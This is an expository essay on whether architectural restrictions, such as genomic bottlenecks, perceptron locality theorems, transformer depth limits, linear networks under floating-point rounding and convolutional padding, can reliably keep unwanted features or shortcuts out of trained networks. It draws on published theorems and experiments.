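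Their test for a harmless bias is a poor guide for a designer worried about shortcuts. It compares the network with the best predictor for the population that supplied the training data. If a hospital's mark on X-rays helps predict disease in that population, the best predictor uses the mark, so by this test a restriction that excludes it is harmful. Collecting more X-rays from the same hospitals makes the problem worse, because it brings a flexible network closer to that predictor. To see the restriction's benefit, the designer has to test the network on X-rays where the mark no longer predicts disease.

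The conclusion that designers "must" build in structure also depended on how much data people could collect and process in 1992. Transformers have much less built-in spatial structure than convolutional networks, but they have since learned to classify images from very large collections. Built-in structure is therefore less necessary than it seemed, although it remains valuable when examples are scarce.

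### What a small genome can specify

Supporters of built-in structure often point to animals, such as colts that can walk within hours of birth and spiders that can hunt from the start. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from innate wiring, not from clever learning. He cites closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. Like Minsky, Zador holds that every learner can learn only some functions, whether or not anyone intended the restriction.

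But the genome is too small to list the connections in a large brain. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) roughly estimates that a roundworm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the 90,000 or so needed to record which of its 302 neurons connect to which. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but a list of the connections in the cortex would need at least 10¹⁵. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also puts this gap at a factor of a million or more.

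The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" takes little space and works for any number of cells. It also excludes every direct long-distance connection, although signals can still cross the brain in many short steps. A genome has no room for millions of separate prohibitions, so it has to use broad rules like this one for most of what it excludes. Learning fills in the details. Young rats, for example, form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, but its contents depend on where they go.

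Shuvaev and colleagues trained a small "genomic" network with about 2,000 weights to generate the starting weights of a larger network that classified handwritten digits and had about 600,000. With the generated weights, the larger network classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. When the larger network was trained to classify pictures of clothing instead, the same starting weights slightly slowed its learning, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

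The researchers used a deeper network for colour photographs. It learned a new task, reading house numbers, faster when they reused the generated weights of its first two layers, but when they reused those of the last two, it did worse than a network that started from random weights. The bottleneck had thus kept some generally useful features in the early layers, along with features near the output that suited only the original task.

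This is weak support for using a bottleneck to keep out a particular feature. Limiting information rules out complicated wiring, but a shortcut may be simpler to encode than the feature the designer wants. For example, a network can measure brightness with little more than a set of equal weights, but it needs many different weights to recognise a tank. More recently, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found on two other tasks that even a strict bottleneck need not reduce performance, so a network can pass through one and keep whatever the task rewards. In the digit experiment, the generated weights were also only a starting point, and later training could change all of them.

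### Concepts that have no address before learning

Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that a genome can't refer directly to concepts a brain has yet to learn. This is another limit on wiring rules, and a larger genome wouldn't remove it. People learn the concept of death during their lives, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it or how. It therefore probably can't specify a circuit that produces fear when someone thinks about death. Turner compares the genome to an AI designer who tries, before training a network, to write a program that will find the network's concept of a tree.

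Under this argument, the senses are an exception because their signals arrive at predictable places. For example, the genome could specify a circuit that detects cute faces in signals from the eyes and triggers a reward.

Turner cites people who are blind from birth to answer a possible objection, that concepts could form in roughly the same place in everyone. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them. Yet they care about other people too, so either no such circuit exists or it isn't what makes people care about each other.

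A designer can't disconnect a concept before training, because the network hasn't formed it yet. A lender, for example, can remove the ethnicity field from a network's input, because the field has a known position. But the network may still form its own concept of ethnicity from postcodes and surnames, much as people born blind form the concept of a person through hearing, touch and language.

If the genome can't refer to learned concepts, it must influence them indirectly. The opening note to Turner's essay connects it to a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes on why this problem makes social instincts hard to explain. In Byrnes's account, large parts of the brain learn from scratch, while hard-wired circuits in older regions steer them with rewards and other training signals. For example, a circuit that responds to sweetness on the tongue can reward a child for eating cake. The learning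 parts of the brain then come to value whatever predicted the reward, including the idea of cake, without the genome having to locate that idea.

On this account, much of the effect of innate structure comes through the training signal. A designer could copy this by wiring in a fixed detector that triggers a penalty. The penalty would discourage an undesired feature only where the feature comes with something the detector can recognise. The feature could still form, and the network might learn a version that the detector misses.

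Several readers disagreed with Turner, some pointing out that human traits are partly heritable. *The heritability of human values* criticises the wider theory behind his essay using behaviour genetics. Heritability alone doesn't settle the question, though, because a gene that made sweetness more rewarding would make a liking for cake heritable without encoding the concept of cake.

Another reader of Turner's essay argued that the genome encoded complex systems for regulating the body long before it encoded large learning brains, so it could attach goals to internal signals, such as hunger, whose meaning was already fixed. Someone who replied accepted this but doubted that it made love for one's family any easier to explain. A designer could do the equivalent by training a detector for the undesired feature separately, freezing it, and wiring it into the new network. The designer would know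 where to find the detector's output, but the network could still form its own version of the feature elsewhere.

A further reply cited imprinting, in which a simple innate circuit guides the learning of a more complex concept. A newly hatched goose follows a large moving object nearby, usually its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. The innate circuit only has to pick out the right target at one stage of development. It fails predictably, since goslings that hatch in front of a person may follow the person instead.

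A comment under Turner's essay also offered evidence that experience shapes even basic perception. It quoted a survey of research on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. Across 16 societies, American undergraduates were the most susceptible, and needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal. San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The survey suggested that growing up among square-cornered buildings may produce the effect. If so, people with the same kind of brain can differ in what they see, which supports the Dreyfuses' decision to add socialisation to their list.

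Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After a conversation with another researcher, he estimated a chance of about 8% for the broader possibility that the genome has access to several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3%, partly because of work from the 1950s on chicks, whose apparently innate pecking grows out of movements they make inside the egg. These figures are personal judgements about what evolution did, not about what a designer could do.

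After training a network, a designer can show it a few pictures of trees, find the unit that responds most strongly, and disconnect it, which would be awkward for a genome to do. The designer does not need to know in advance where the concept will form, but this method repairs a trained network rather than constraining what it can learn. If the network has spread the concept over many units, disconnecting that one may make little difference.

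## Theorems on what a restricted network cannot compute

Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that a network cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece if it only adds up the outputs of detectors that each see a small area. No choice of training data or amount of training can change this. Such theorems are the best argument for controlling a network through its structure, and researchers have since proved similar ones for transformers. But each theorem applies to a mathematical model, and the system people actually run may be able to do things the model can't.

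### Why local votes cannot detect connectedness

The perceptron in the book judges a black-and-white figure X in two stages. Detectors φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ first examine the figure independently, and each gives 1 or 0. A threshold unit then answers "yes" if the weighted total of these results exceeds a threshold θ:

α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ.

Training can change the weights and the threshold, but not the detectors. In a *diameter-limited* perceptron, each detector depends only on points within a circle of fixed diameter. It can compute any function of those points, and the machine can have as many detectors as the designer likes.

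The proof needs only four figures. Each can be drawn as three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar (0) or the bottom bar (1).

| Figure | Left upright joins middle to | Right upright joins middle to | In one piece? | Example total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | top | top | No, the bottom bar is separate | 7 |
| (1,0) | bottom | top | Yes | 10 |
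| (0,1) | top | bottom | Yes | 9 |
| (1,1) | bottom | bottom | No, the top bar is separate | 12 |

Suppose the bars are several times longer than the diameter, so that no detector sees both ends. The detectors near the left end contribute an amount L(a) that depends only on the left upright, and those near the right end contribute R(b), which depends only on the right upright. All the others contribute the same amount M to each figure. The total is therefore S(a,b) = L(a) + R(b) + M, and

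S(1,0) + S(0,1) = L(0) + L(1) + R(0) + R(1) + 2M = S(0,0) + S(1,1).

The machine accepts both connected figures only if S(1,0) and S(0,1) each exceed θ, so their sum must exceed 2θ. It rejects both disconnected figures only if S(0,0) and S(1,1) are each at most θ, so their sum must be at most 2θ. The two sums are equal, so no choice of weights and threshold gets all four figures right.

In the last column of the table, moving the left upright adds 3 to the total and moving the right one adds 2. A threshold of 8 is correct for the first three figures. But both changes together give (1,1) the highest total, although it is in two pieces.

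This argument relies only on the geometry of the figures and the algebra of a weighted sum. As Minsky and Papert noted, it involves neither learning nor probability. It therefore also applies to training methods invented after 1969.

The result depends on which feature the designer wants to exclude and on what "local" means. The book also considers detectors that can each depend on only a few points, anywhere in the picture. Three points per detector are enough to test whether a figure is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The machine needs one detector for every three points in a line, which fires if the outer two are black and the middle one is white. If no detector fires, the figure is convex. This restriction therefore doesn't exclude convexity, even though convexity seems to be a property of the whole shape.

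Connectedness is much harder for such a machine to detect. Minsky and Papert reported that a perceptron that detects it on a 100-by-100 grid whose edges wrap around needs detectors that each take input from many hundreds of points.

### What more layers change

The theorem depends on the machine having only a single weighted vote after the detectors. Let a and b record the positions of the left and right uprights, which local detectors can supply. A figure is in one piece when exactly one of a and b is 1. An extra layer with two threshold units can compute this. One unit gives 1 when a + b exceeds 0.5, the other when a + b exceeds 1.5, and the output subtracts the second from the first. The results for the four figures are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

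A large enough extra layer can recognise connectedness in every image of a given size. The layer can contain one unit for each connected figure, which responds only when the image matches that figure exactly, and the network's output is "yes" if any unit responds. This is impractical because even a 10 by 10 pixel grid has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible figures.

A deep network can check whether the black pixels are all connected using far fewer units than a shallow one. It first marks one black pixel. Each layer then marks every black pixel next to a marked one, and at the end the network checks whether any black pixel remains unmarked. Each unit in the marking layers receives only a small neighbourhood, but the mark can travel any distance if there are enough layers, just as receptive fields widen with depth. A path that winds back and forth across a 100-by-100 grid can be about 5,000 pixels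 long, so the mark may need about 5,000 layers.

*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* compares this kind of step-by-step tracing with a parallel method that tests every curve that might divide the figure in two. The parallel method takes fewer steps but needs a vast amount of computation. A limit on depth can therefore greatly increase the computation needed to determine connectedness, even where it doesn't make the task impossible.

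Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, including XOR, the "exactly one" rule. In *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, Liu (2024) therefore rejects the popular story that *Perceptrons* surprised network researchers by showing that their machines couldn't compute XOR. Researchers did lack a way to train more than one layer. Bernard Widrow, who built some of the early machines, recalled that his group could adapt a first layer as long as the second was fixed, but never found a method for adapting both.

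In the 1980s, researchers showed that backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the error, could train several layers together. Minsky and Papert responded in a 1988 edition of their book, with new chapters arguing that little of importance had changed since 1969. According to Liu, they objected that training by small steps that reduce the error would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, and that nobody had proved the method would work on larger problems.

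Large multilayer networks have since proved this forecast about training wrong, but the theorem about connectedness remains true because it covers every setting of the weights. If a designer in 1970 had added a second trainable layer and relied on the difficulty of training it to keep a feature out, they would have lost that protection when backpropagation arrived.

### One layer of attention and the induction task

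Researchers have proved comparable results for transformers using the *induction task*, in which the network must find the previous occurrence of the last token in a sequence and output the token that followed it. In the sequence A C B A D B A, the last token is A and the previous A is followed by D, so the answer is D. Language models use this operation to continue a name or phrase that has already appeared in a text, and researchers call the parts that carry it out *induction heads*.

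Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve this task for sequences of n tokens only if its size, hmp, grows at least in proportion to n. Here h is the number of attention heads, each of which computes its own weighted mix of the tokens, m is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and p is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

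The proof turns the network into a way of sending a message. Alice has k bits and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, because a shorter one couldn't distinguish all 2ᵏ possible strings.

They now write a sequence of k pairs followed by a question mark. The second token in each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first is 0, except in the pair that Bob wants, where it is a question mark. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob's choice of the third, the sequence is

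0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

With only one layer, the final question mark's attention weight on another token depends on that token and its position, but not on the token's neighbours. Alice can therefore calculate the total weight and weighted average of her own tokens for each head without knowing which bit Bob wants. She sends these figures to Bob, who combines them with his own to work out the network's answer. Her message is hmp bits long, up to a constant factor. It must contain at least k bits, so the network can't solve the task if hmp is too small relative to k. As with the votes in the perceptron, the network combines the contributions of Alice's and Bob's tokens only after it has lost the information about which tokens were paired.

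A second layer solves the problem because the first can record each token's predecessor:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | C | B | A | D | B | A |
| Recorded predecessor | none | A | C | B | A | D | B |

In the second layer, the last A matches the two positions whose recorded predecessor is A, which are C in position 2 and D in position 5, and the network takes the later one. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head in each layer is enough for a simple version of the task. The first layer needs only the tokens' relative positions, and the second needs only to compare their contents. According to Sanford and colleagues, a two-layer network can keep h and m constant as n grows, while p grows only with the logarithm of n.

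Training experiments agree with the theory. Sanford and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), two-layer transformers suddenly improved to 99.99% accuracy when this circuit formed. The first layer contributed almost entirely through what it passed to the second, since accuracy fell by just 0.01 percentage points when the researchers removed only its direct effect on the output.

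The lower bound is weaker in practice than the paper's title suggests. For a single layer with 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number, the size hmp is about 2.1 million. Alice sends at least 3p bits for each number, and the sequence is about twice as long as her string, so the proof rules out the task only for sequences longer than about 12 million tokens. A designer who wants the guarantee to hold at ordinary lengths would need a far smaller layer or a proof of a tighter bound.

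*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that a single layer also can't check whether brackets are correctly nested if its size grows more slowly than the sequence.

A designer also can't treat the lack of a known solution as proof of a limit. A harder form of the induction task requires the network to match the last k tokens instead of one. Researchers had solved it for every k with three layers, and some had argued that shallow transformers need a number of heads that grows with k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) then proved that two layers are enough for any k.

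### Fixed depth and written steps

More layers do not remove every limit. In the *k-hop* version of the induction task, the network performs k lookups in a row, each starting where the previous one landed. It can speed this up by doubling the number of lookups covered at each step. Once every position has stored where one lookup leads, each position can go to its stored destination and copy the destination stored there, which is where two lookups lead. Repeating this gives four, then eight, so 1,024 lookups take ten doublings.

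Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky argued in earlier work that transformers of limited size can't do much better, and need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of k. That result depends on an unproved conjecture about connectedness, which holds that many parallel processors with limited memory cannot quickly tell one large ring of linked points from two rings half the size.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a broader limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can compute everything that such transformers can. Most theorists believe that these circuits can't solve certain problems that take many steps, but nobody has proved it.

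One such problem is to follow five cups through a long list of rearrangements and give their final order. Each rearrangement is easy, but the network has to combine all of them in a fixed number of layers. If it can write down the current order after each rearrangement, the problem becomes simple, because each step needs only the last written order and the next rearrangement. A transformer with 50 layers that writes 1,000 such steps performs 50,000 layers of computation in sequence.

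*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that an idealised transformer can follow the cups through a list of any length if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way.

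A limit on depth therefore constrains what a network can work out before it writes its next token, including any moves it plans ahead in a game. It constrains a language model much less if the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers, as many now do. The model uses the same weights whether or not it writes out its reasoning, so the designer can't determine from the number of layers what it can compute.

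### A linear network that computed non-linear functions

The arithmetic inside a computer can undermine a theorem even when the network's diagram matches the one in the proof. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, possibly with a constant added. Two such layers in a row are equivalent to one, since, leaving out the constants,

W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x,

where W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights. A *deep linear network*, which consists entirely of these layers, can therefore compute only what a single linear layer can, no matter how deep it is. This is a proof about the hypothesis space, and it excludes the "exactly one" rule.

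OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), by Jakob Foerster, describes a way around it. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In a common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number, u, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. The software Foerster used replaced anything smaller with zero in most of its operations.

Sums near u then depend on the order of addition. The exact sum of 2.5u, −1.6u and u is 1.9u. If the computer starts by adding the first two numbers, it gets 0.9u, replaces it with zero, and ends with u. If it starts with the last two, it gets −0.6u, replaces it with zero, and ends with 2.5u.

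A network can use this rounding to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs x and y each be either 0 (off) or u (on). The first layer computes h = 0.6(x + y), which in exact arithmetic is 0, 0.6u or 1.2u. The computer rounds 0.6u to zero, so h is positive only when both inputs are on. The next layer computes x + y − (5/3)h, which is u when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Both layers compute only weighted sums, but together they compute a function that the theorem excludes.

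Foerster tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A deep linear network trained with backpropagation classified 94% of its training images and 92% of new ones correctly. Backpropagation calculates each weight's effect as if the arithmetic were exact, so it doesn't account for the rounding. Foerster then scaled the network's internal values down to the range near u and trained it with evolution strategies, a method that tries small random changes to the weights, runs the network with each, and moves the weights towards the changes that improved its results. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones.

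Foerster attributed the improvement to the rounding, but he reported no run that used evolution strategies on the same network without it. He would have needed that comparison to separate the effect of the rounding from that of the training method. The calculation with x and y shows directly that the network can compute a non-linear function, regardless of this comparison. *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) also describes a later project that exploited rounding to train a network whose activation function was linear on paper.

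A designer is unlikely to run into this problem by accident, since Foerster had to bring the values into an extremely small range and replace the usual training method. But a training method that responds to how the machine actually behaves may still find a feature that backpropagation never finds.

The designer can also close this gap after training by multiplying the weight tables together and running the resulting single layer. In Foerster's network, this would replace about 670,000 weights with 7,840, not counting the added constants. There would then be no later layer to use the results of the rounding.

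Limited precision can also make a restriction stronger. A perceptron can tell whether the number of black points is odd by using detectors that each check whether a certain set of points is all black. But if its totals for odd and even counts must differ by at least 1, its largest weight at least doubles with each added point and exceeds a million for 21 points. Minsky and Papert argued that for some tasks with more than about 20 points, no simple analogue device could store weights of such different sizes, so no such device could compute these features even though a perceptron can in theory.

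### When a theorem protects a real system

Before relying on a theorem, a designer has to check that it rules out every usable substitute for the feature, that the running system matches the mathematical model, and that no other part of the system restores the ability to compute the feature.

A diameter-limited perceptron can exactly compute a substitute for connectedness, the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes. This equals the number of black pixels, minus the number of black pairs that share a side, plus the number of 2-by-2 squares that are entirely black. For example, a bar of three pixels gives 3 − 2 = 1, while a ring of eight pixels around a white one gives 8 − 8 = 0. Detectors that each cover at most four neighbouring pixels are enough for all three counts, and the perceptron can combine them in a single weighted sum.

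The number of pieces minus the number of holes is 1 for all four figures in the proof, because each disconnected figure has two pieces and one hole, while each connected one has one piece and no holes. This count therefore can't be used to tell them apart, as the theorem requires. But if a designer trains the machine only on figures without holes, the count equals the number of pieces, and the machine can recognise connected figures perfectly. The theorem still holds for the set of all figures, but it doesn't rule out recognising connectedness in the figures the machine is likely to be given.

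Memorisation can also substitute for induction. If "Curie" often follows "Marie" in the training data, a one-layer transformer can learn to complete the name without looking back through the text. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, the first layer helped with the task early in training, before the induction circuit took over, perhaps through memorised associations of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer transformer completing some names, and a designer who tested it only on famous names would wrongly conclude that it could do induction.

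The proofs themselves suggest ways to check whether a running system matches the model. For a diameter-limited perceptron, the designer can feed in the four figures, read the totals before the threshold, and calculate

S(1,0) + S(0,1) − S(0,0) − S(1,1).

In the model this is always zero. A clearly nonzero result means that some part of the machine combines information from both ends. For a deep linear network without constants, the designer can check whether the output for x + y equals the sum of the outputs for x and y, including at the very small values where rounding matters. These checks can reveal a mismatch but can't rule one out, because the network may depart from the model only on inputs that nobody tried. The designer also has to examine the software, the number format and details such as the padding at an image's borders.

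A theorem about a restricted network remains true when that network becomes part of a larger system, but it doesn't cover the system that makes the final decision. To check that system, the designer has to follow the information from the input to the decision. Suppose an engineer feeds the results of a diameter-limited perceptron's detectors to another trained network instead of a single vote. If some detectors pass on individual pixels, the second network receives the entire figure and can learn to test whether it is connected. A language model can also recover a missing ability by writing out its steps, as with the cups, or by sending the problem to a program it is allowed to run.

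### What the system loses along with the feature

A theorem that excludes an undesired feature also excludes every other function that divides the figures in the proof in the same way. In the four-figure proof, a perceptron that can't detect connectedness also can't tell whether a figure contains a hole, since only the two disconnected figures contain one. It can't tell whether a path leads from the top bar to the bottom one either, because only the connected figures have such a path. A machine that inspects circuit boards for broken tracks, or checks whether a maze has a way through, needs these abilities.

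Minsky and Papert complained that supporters of learning machines rarely analysed which behaviours their designs ruled out, though they didn't regard such losses as a reason to avoid structure. A designer who excludes a feature on purpose needs the same analysis to find out what else the design rules out.

Blocking an unwanted ability this way can severely limit a language model's usefulness. Suppose a company wants to prevent a model from repeating a password that a user typed earlier in a conversation. A small enough one-layer transformer couldn't look up and copy arbitrary strings from a long text, so the theorem might help if the model also couldn't write out intermediate steps or use other programs. But the model also couldn't reuse a new name, follow a pattern in the user's examples, or check deeply nested brackets in a long program.

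The theorem limits the model's ability to look up anything in the text, so the limit can't apply to passwords without also applying to names. To exclude only the password, the company would have to remove it from the text before the model receives it, or train the model not to repeat it.

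## Experiments on local connectivity in image networks

Experiments can test whether restrictions similar to those proved for idealised networks hold in trained networks, and convolutional image networks are the best-studied case. Their designers used local connectivity and weight sharing so that a network would recognise an object wherever it appeared. Researchers later found that these networks still receive information about position through the borders of the image and through downsampling, although many people had assumed that they could not learn where things were. Some other restrictions on these networks worked as intended.

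### What the early designers wanted from local connectivity

*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a layered network that learned without labels to recognise patterns by shape, regardless of position. Units that detect local features alternate with C-cells, which respond when a feature appears anywhere in a small area. In a computer simulation, Fukushima presented a set of patterns repeatedly until each one activated its own C-cell in the last layer and no other. Fukushima reported that a pattern's position did not affect these responses "at all", and neither did small changes in its shape or size.

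*Generalization and network design strategies* (LeCun, 1989) compared five networks on 16-by-16-pixel images of digits, using 320 images for training and 160 for testing. LeCun's main aim was for networks to learn from few examples.

| Network | Trainable weights | New digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no hidden layer | 2,570 | 80% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 3,214 | 87% |
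| Locally connected, two hidden layers | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| The same, with weight sharing in the first hidden layer | 1,132 | 94% |
| The same, with weight sharing in both | 1,060 | 98.4% |

Local connectivity alone gained only 1.5 percentage points over the fully connected network with a hidden layer, or two or three digits out of 160. Most of the improvement came with weight sharing. The networks also had different numbers of layers and units, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of either restriction.

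In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), LeCun, Boser and colleagues applied the approach to postcodes from the US Postal Service. Earlier work had used hand-chosen weights in the first few layers, but this network learned all its weights within a heavily constrained structure. It had an error rate of 1% when allowed to reject about 9% of the digits. The same group explained in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) that building knowledge of the task into a network's architecture can greatly improve how well it generalises.

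A restriction that holds only roughly can still serve that purpose. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio claimed only "some degree" of invariance to shifts and distortions, which is much weaker than Fukushima's claim that position did not affect the response "at all". A designer who wants to rule out position as a feature needs complete invariance to shifts.

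### Whether a network that favours edges can measure brightness

In his study of the tank legend, Gwern also considers whether a modern convolutional network could make the same mistake of classifying pictures by their average brightness. He thinks this is much less likely than it was in the 1960s, partly because convolutional networks have a built-in bias towards edges and small geometric patterns rather than global averages. His other reasons include standardising the pixel values and randomly brightening or darkening the training pictures, neither of which depends on the architecture.

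A convolutional network can compute average brightness. If all nine weights of a 3-by-3 filter are 1/9, each response is the average of a small patch, and averaging all the responses gives the image's mean brightness, apart from error at the border. A filter with a weight of 1 in the centre and zeros around it copies each pixel, so averaging its responses gives the exact mean, even with zero padding.

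Suppose the designer prevents this by forcing the weights of every filter to sum to zero, as they do in the Laplacian filter of the 1964 tank recogniser. Away from the border, such a filter gives 0 wherever the image is uniform. But zero padding surrounds the image with black, so the filter detects an edge there. On a uniform 4-by-4 image of brightness c, the Laplacian (the four neighbours minus four times the centre) gives

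- 2c − 4c = −2c at each of the 4 corners,
- 3c − 4c = −c at each of the 8 other border pixels,
- 4c − 4c = 0 at each of the 4 inner pixels.

The total is −16c, so the mean is −c, and global average pooling recovers the brightness exactly. If the network replaces negative numbers with zero before pooling, training can reverse the signs of the filter's weights to get a mean of +c.

On a uniform image n pixels wide, the mean is −4c/n. For an image 224 pixels wide, this is only −c/56, but a later weight of −56 restores it to c. In an ordinary photograph, the inner pixels cancel out of the total, leaving the brightness of the border pixels, with the corners counted twice. The network can therefore measure the brightness of the image's border, which in a landscape includes a strip of sky.

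Gwern expected the filters of a brightness detector to look like random noise, so anyone who plotted them would notice the problem. But the averaging filter would look smooth, and a researcher could easily mistake the Laplacian, a textbook edge detector, for a sign that the network had learned the right thing.

These calculations concern what the network can compute, but Gwern's claim is about what training tends to find, so he may still be right. An experimenter could check by training many networks on pictures in which brightness and shape both predict the label, then testing them on pictures in which the two predict different labels. Researchers have run a similar experiment on position.

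### How position leaks in at the border

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, contain information about position. Both had been trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in 1,000 classes. The researchers froze the networks' weights and trained a probe, a single convolutional layer, to turn their internal activity into a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The correct map is the same for every picture, so the probe can produce it only if the activity contains information about position. The probe scored 1 if it ranked the map's pixels by brightness in the right order, and 0 if its ranking was unrelated to the right one.

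| Input to the probe | Score on photographs | Score on plain white images |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Activity of VGG-16 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Activity of ResNet-152 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A white image has no content that could reveal position, so the information must have come from the border. When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG-16, its score on photographs fell to 0.38. They kept the weights learned with padding, so part of this drop may reflect damage to the network. But they also tested the probe without any other network, and adding a two-pixel-wide frame of zeros to its input raised its score from 0.01 to 0.40.

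The score was 0.10 for activity from the first block of VGG-16's layers and 0.66 for the fifth. This fits the fact that receptive fields widen with depth, which lets more units respond to the border. Padding made the position information available, but the training task affected how much of it the network retained. The score rose to 0.98 for a VGG network trained to label every pixel with the kind of object it belonged to, a task where position helps.

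Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, directly tested whether a network uses position to make decisions, which a probe can't establish. They placed the same small patch in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of an image and trained a network to identify the corner. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5-by-5 filter, followed by max pooling over the whole image. It classified every image correctly, although people generally expected such a network to do no better than chance.

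A row of five pixels is enough to illustrate how this works. Suppose a filter copies each pixel one place to the left:

| Input | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 |

The filter shifts the first 1 off the end of the row, so the pooling doesn't include it. The maximum therefore depends on where the 1 was, even though the filter uses the same weights everywhere and the pooling ignores position.

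In a second experiment, Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether networks would rely on position instead of the feature they were supposed to learn. Each image contained a red block and a green block on a black background, and the task was to identify which was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and the others near the bottom, so height also predicted the answer. One set of test images kept this pattern and another reversed it. The researchers trained ten four-layer networks for each way of treating the border. "Full padding" adds enough zeros that every filter weight is applied to every pixel, which makes the output larger than the input.

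| Treatment of the border | Correct, same heights | Correct, heights swapped | Can a Laplacian reveal uniform brightness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% | No |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% | Yes |
| Wrapping around | 73.7% | 73.7% | No |
| Full padding | 89.7% | 89.7% | Yes |

With no padding or ordinary zero padding, the networks relied almost entirely on height. The results varied by less than one percentage point between runs, so training found this shortcut every time. With the other two treatments, swapping the heights made no difference, and the networks had to learn the order of the colours. This is good evidence that a structural restriction can replace a shortcut with the intended feature, though the restricted networks were less accurate when the shortcut still worked.

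The last column extends the earlier brightness calculation to the other treatments. Full padding also gives the Laplacian a response of +c at each of the 16 positions just outside a uniform 4-by-4 image. These cancel the −16c from inside the border, but if the network replaces negative responses with zero before averaging, only the +16c remains. Full padding removed position as a cue in the experiment, but it still lets the network detect brightness. Leaving out the padding blocks brightness but keeps position available as a cue. Wrapping the image around blocks both, but it joins opposite edges, and Kayhan and van Gemert blamed its lower accuracy on the false content this creates.

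Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that a network without padding can't encode position, which seems to contradict the first row of the table. The two results probably concern different features. Without padding, every unit in a layer receives the same input from a plain image, so nothing distinguishes one place from another. But when the image contains an object, fewer placements of the filter cover the object if it is near the border than if it is in the middle, and the network can use this difference. A designer who wants to exclude "position" therefore has to specify whether this means the location of a unit or of an object.

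Kayhan and van Gemert also measured how far from the border the leak extends. They put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, surrounded the square with more and more black, and trained networks to tell the corners apart. ResNet-18 still succeeded with 128 extra pixels on each side. No pixel in a standard picture 224 pixels wide is more than 112 pixels from the border, so position can leak into the whole picture. BagNet-33, a network whose final units have receptive fields only 33 pixels wide, succeeded only near the border. When the researchers froze the convolutional weights and trained only the final classification layer, weights learned on ImageNet worked farther from the border than random ones, so ordinary training on photographs had strengthened the leak.

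Using full padding to remove position cues helped most when training data were scarce. With 50 training pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 classified 31.1% of new pictures correctly with full padding and 26.4% with ordinary padding. With all the training data, the two versions did about equally well. Full padding made training 15% slower. Kayhan and van Gemert pointed out that position can be a legitimate cue, since photographers tend to put the sky at the top and sofas near the bottom.

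### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

Even with full padding, the networks' answers still depended somewhat on position. Kayhan and van Gemert gave ResNet-34 pairs of differently shifted copies of the same photograph. It assigned both copies to the same class 87.6% of the time with ordinary padding and 90.1% with full padding. Changing how the network reduced the resolution of its internal grids raised this to 91.5%.

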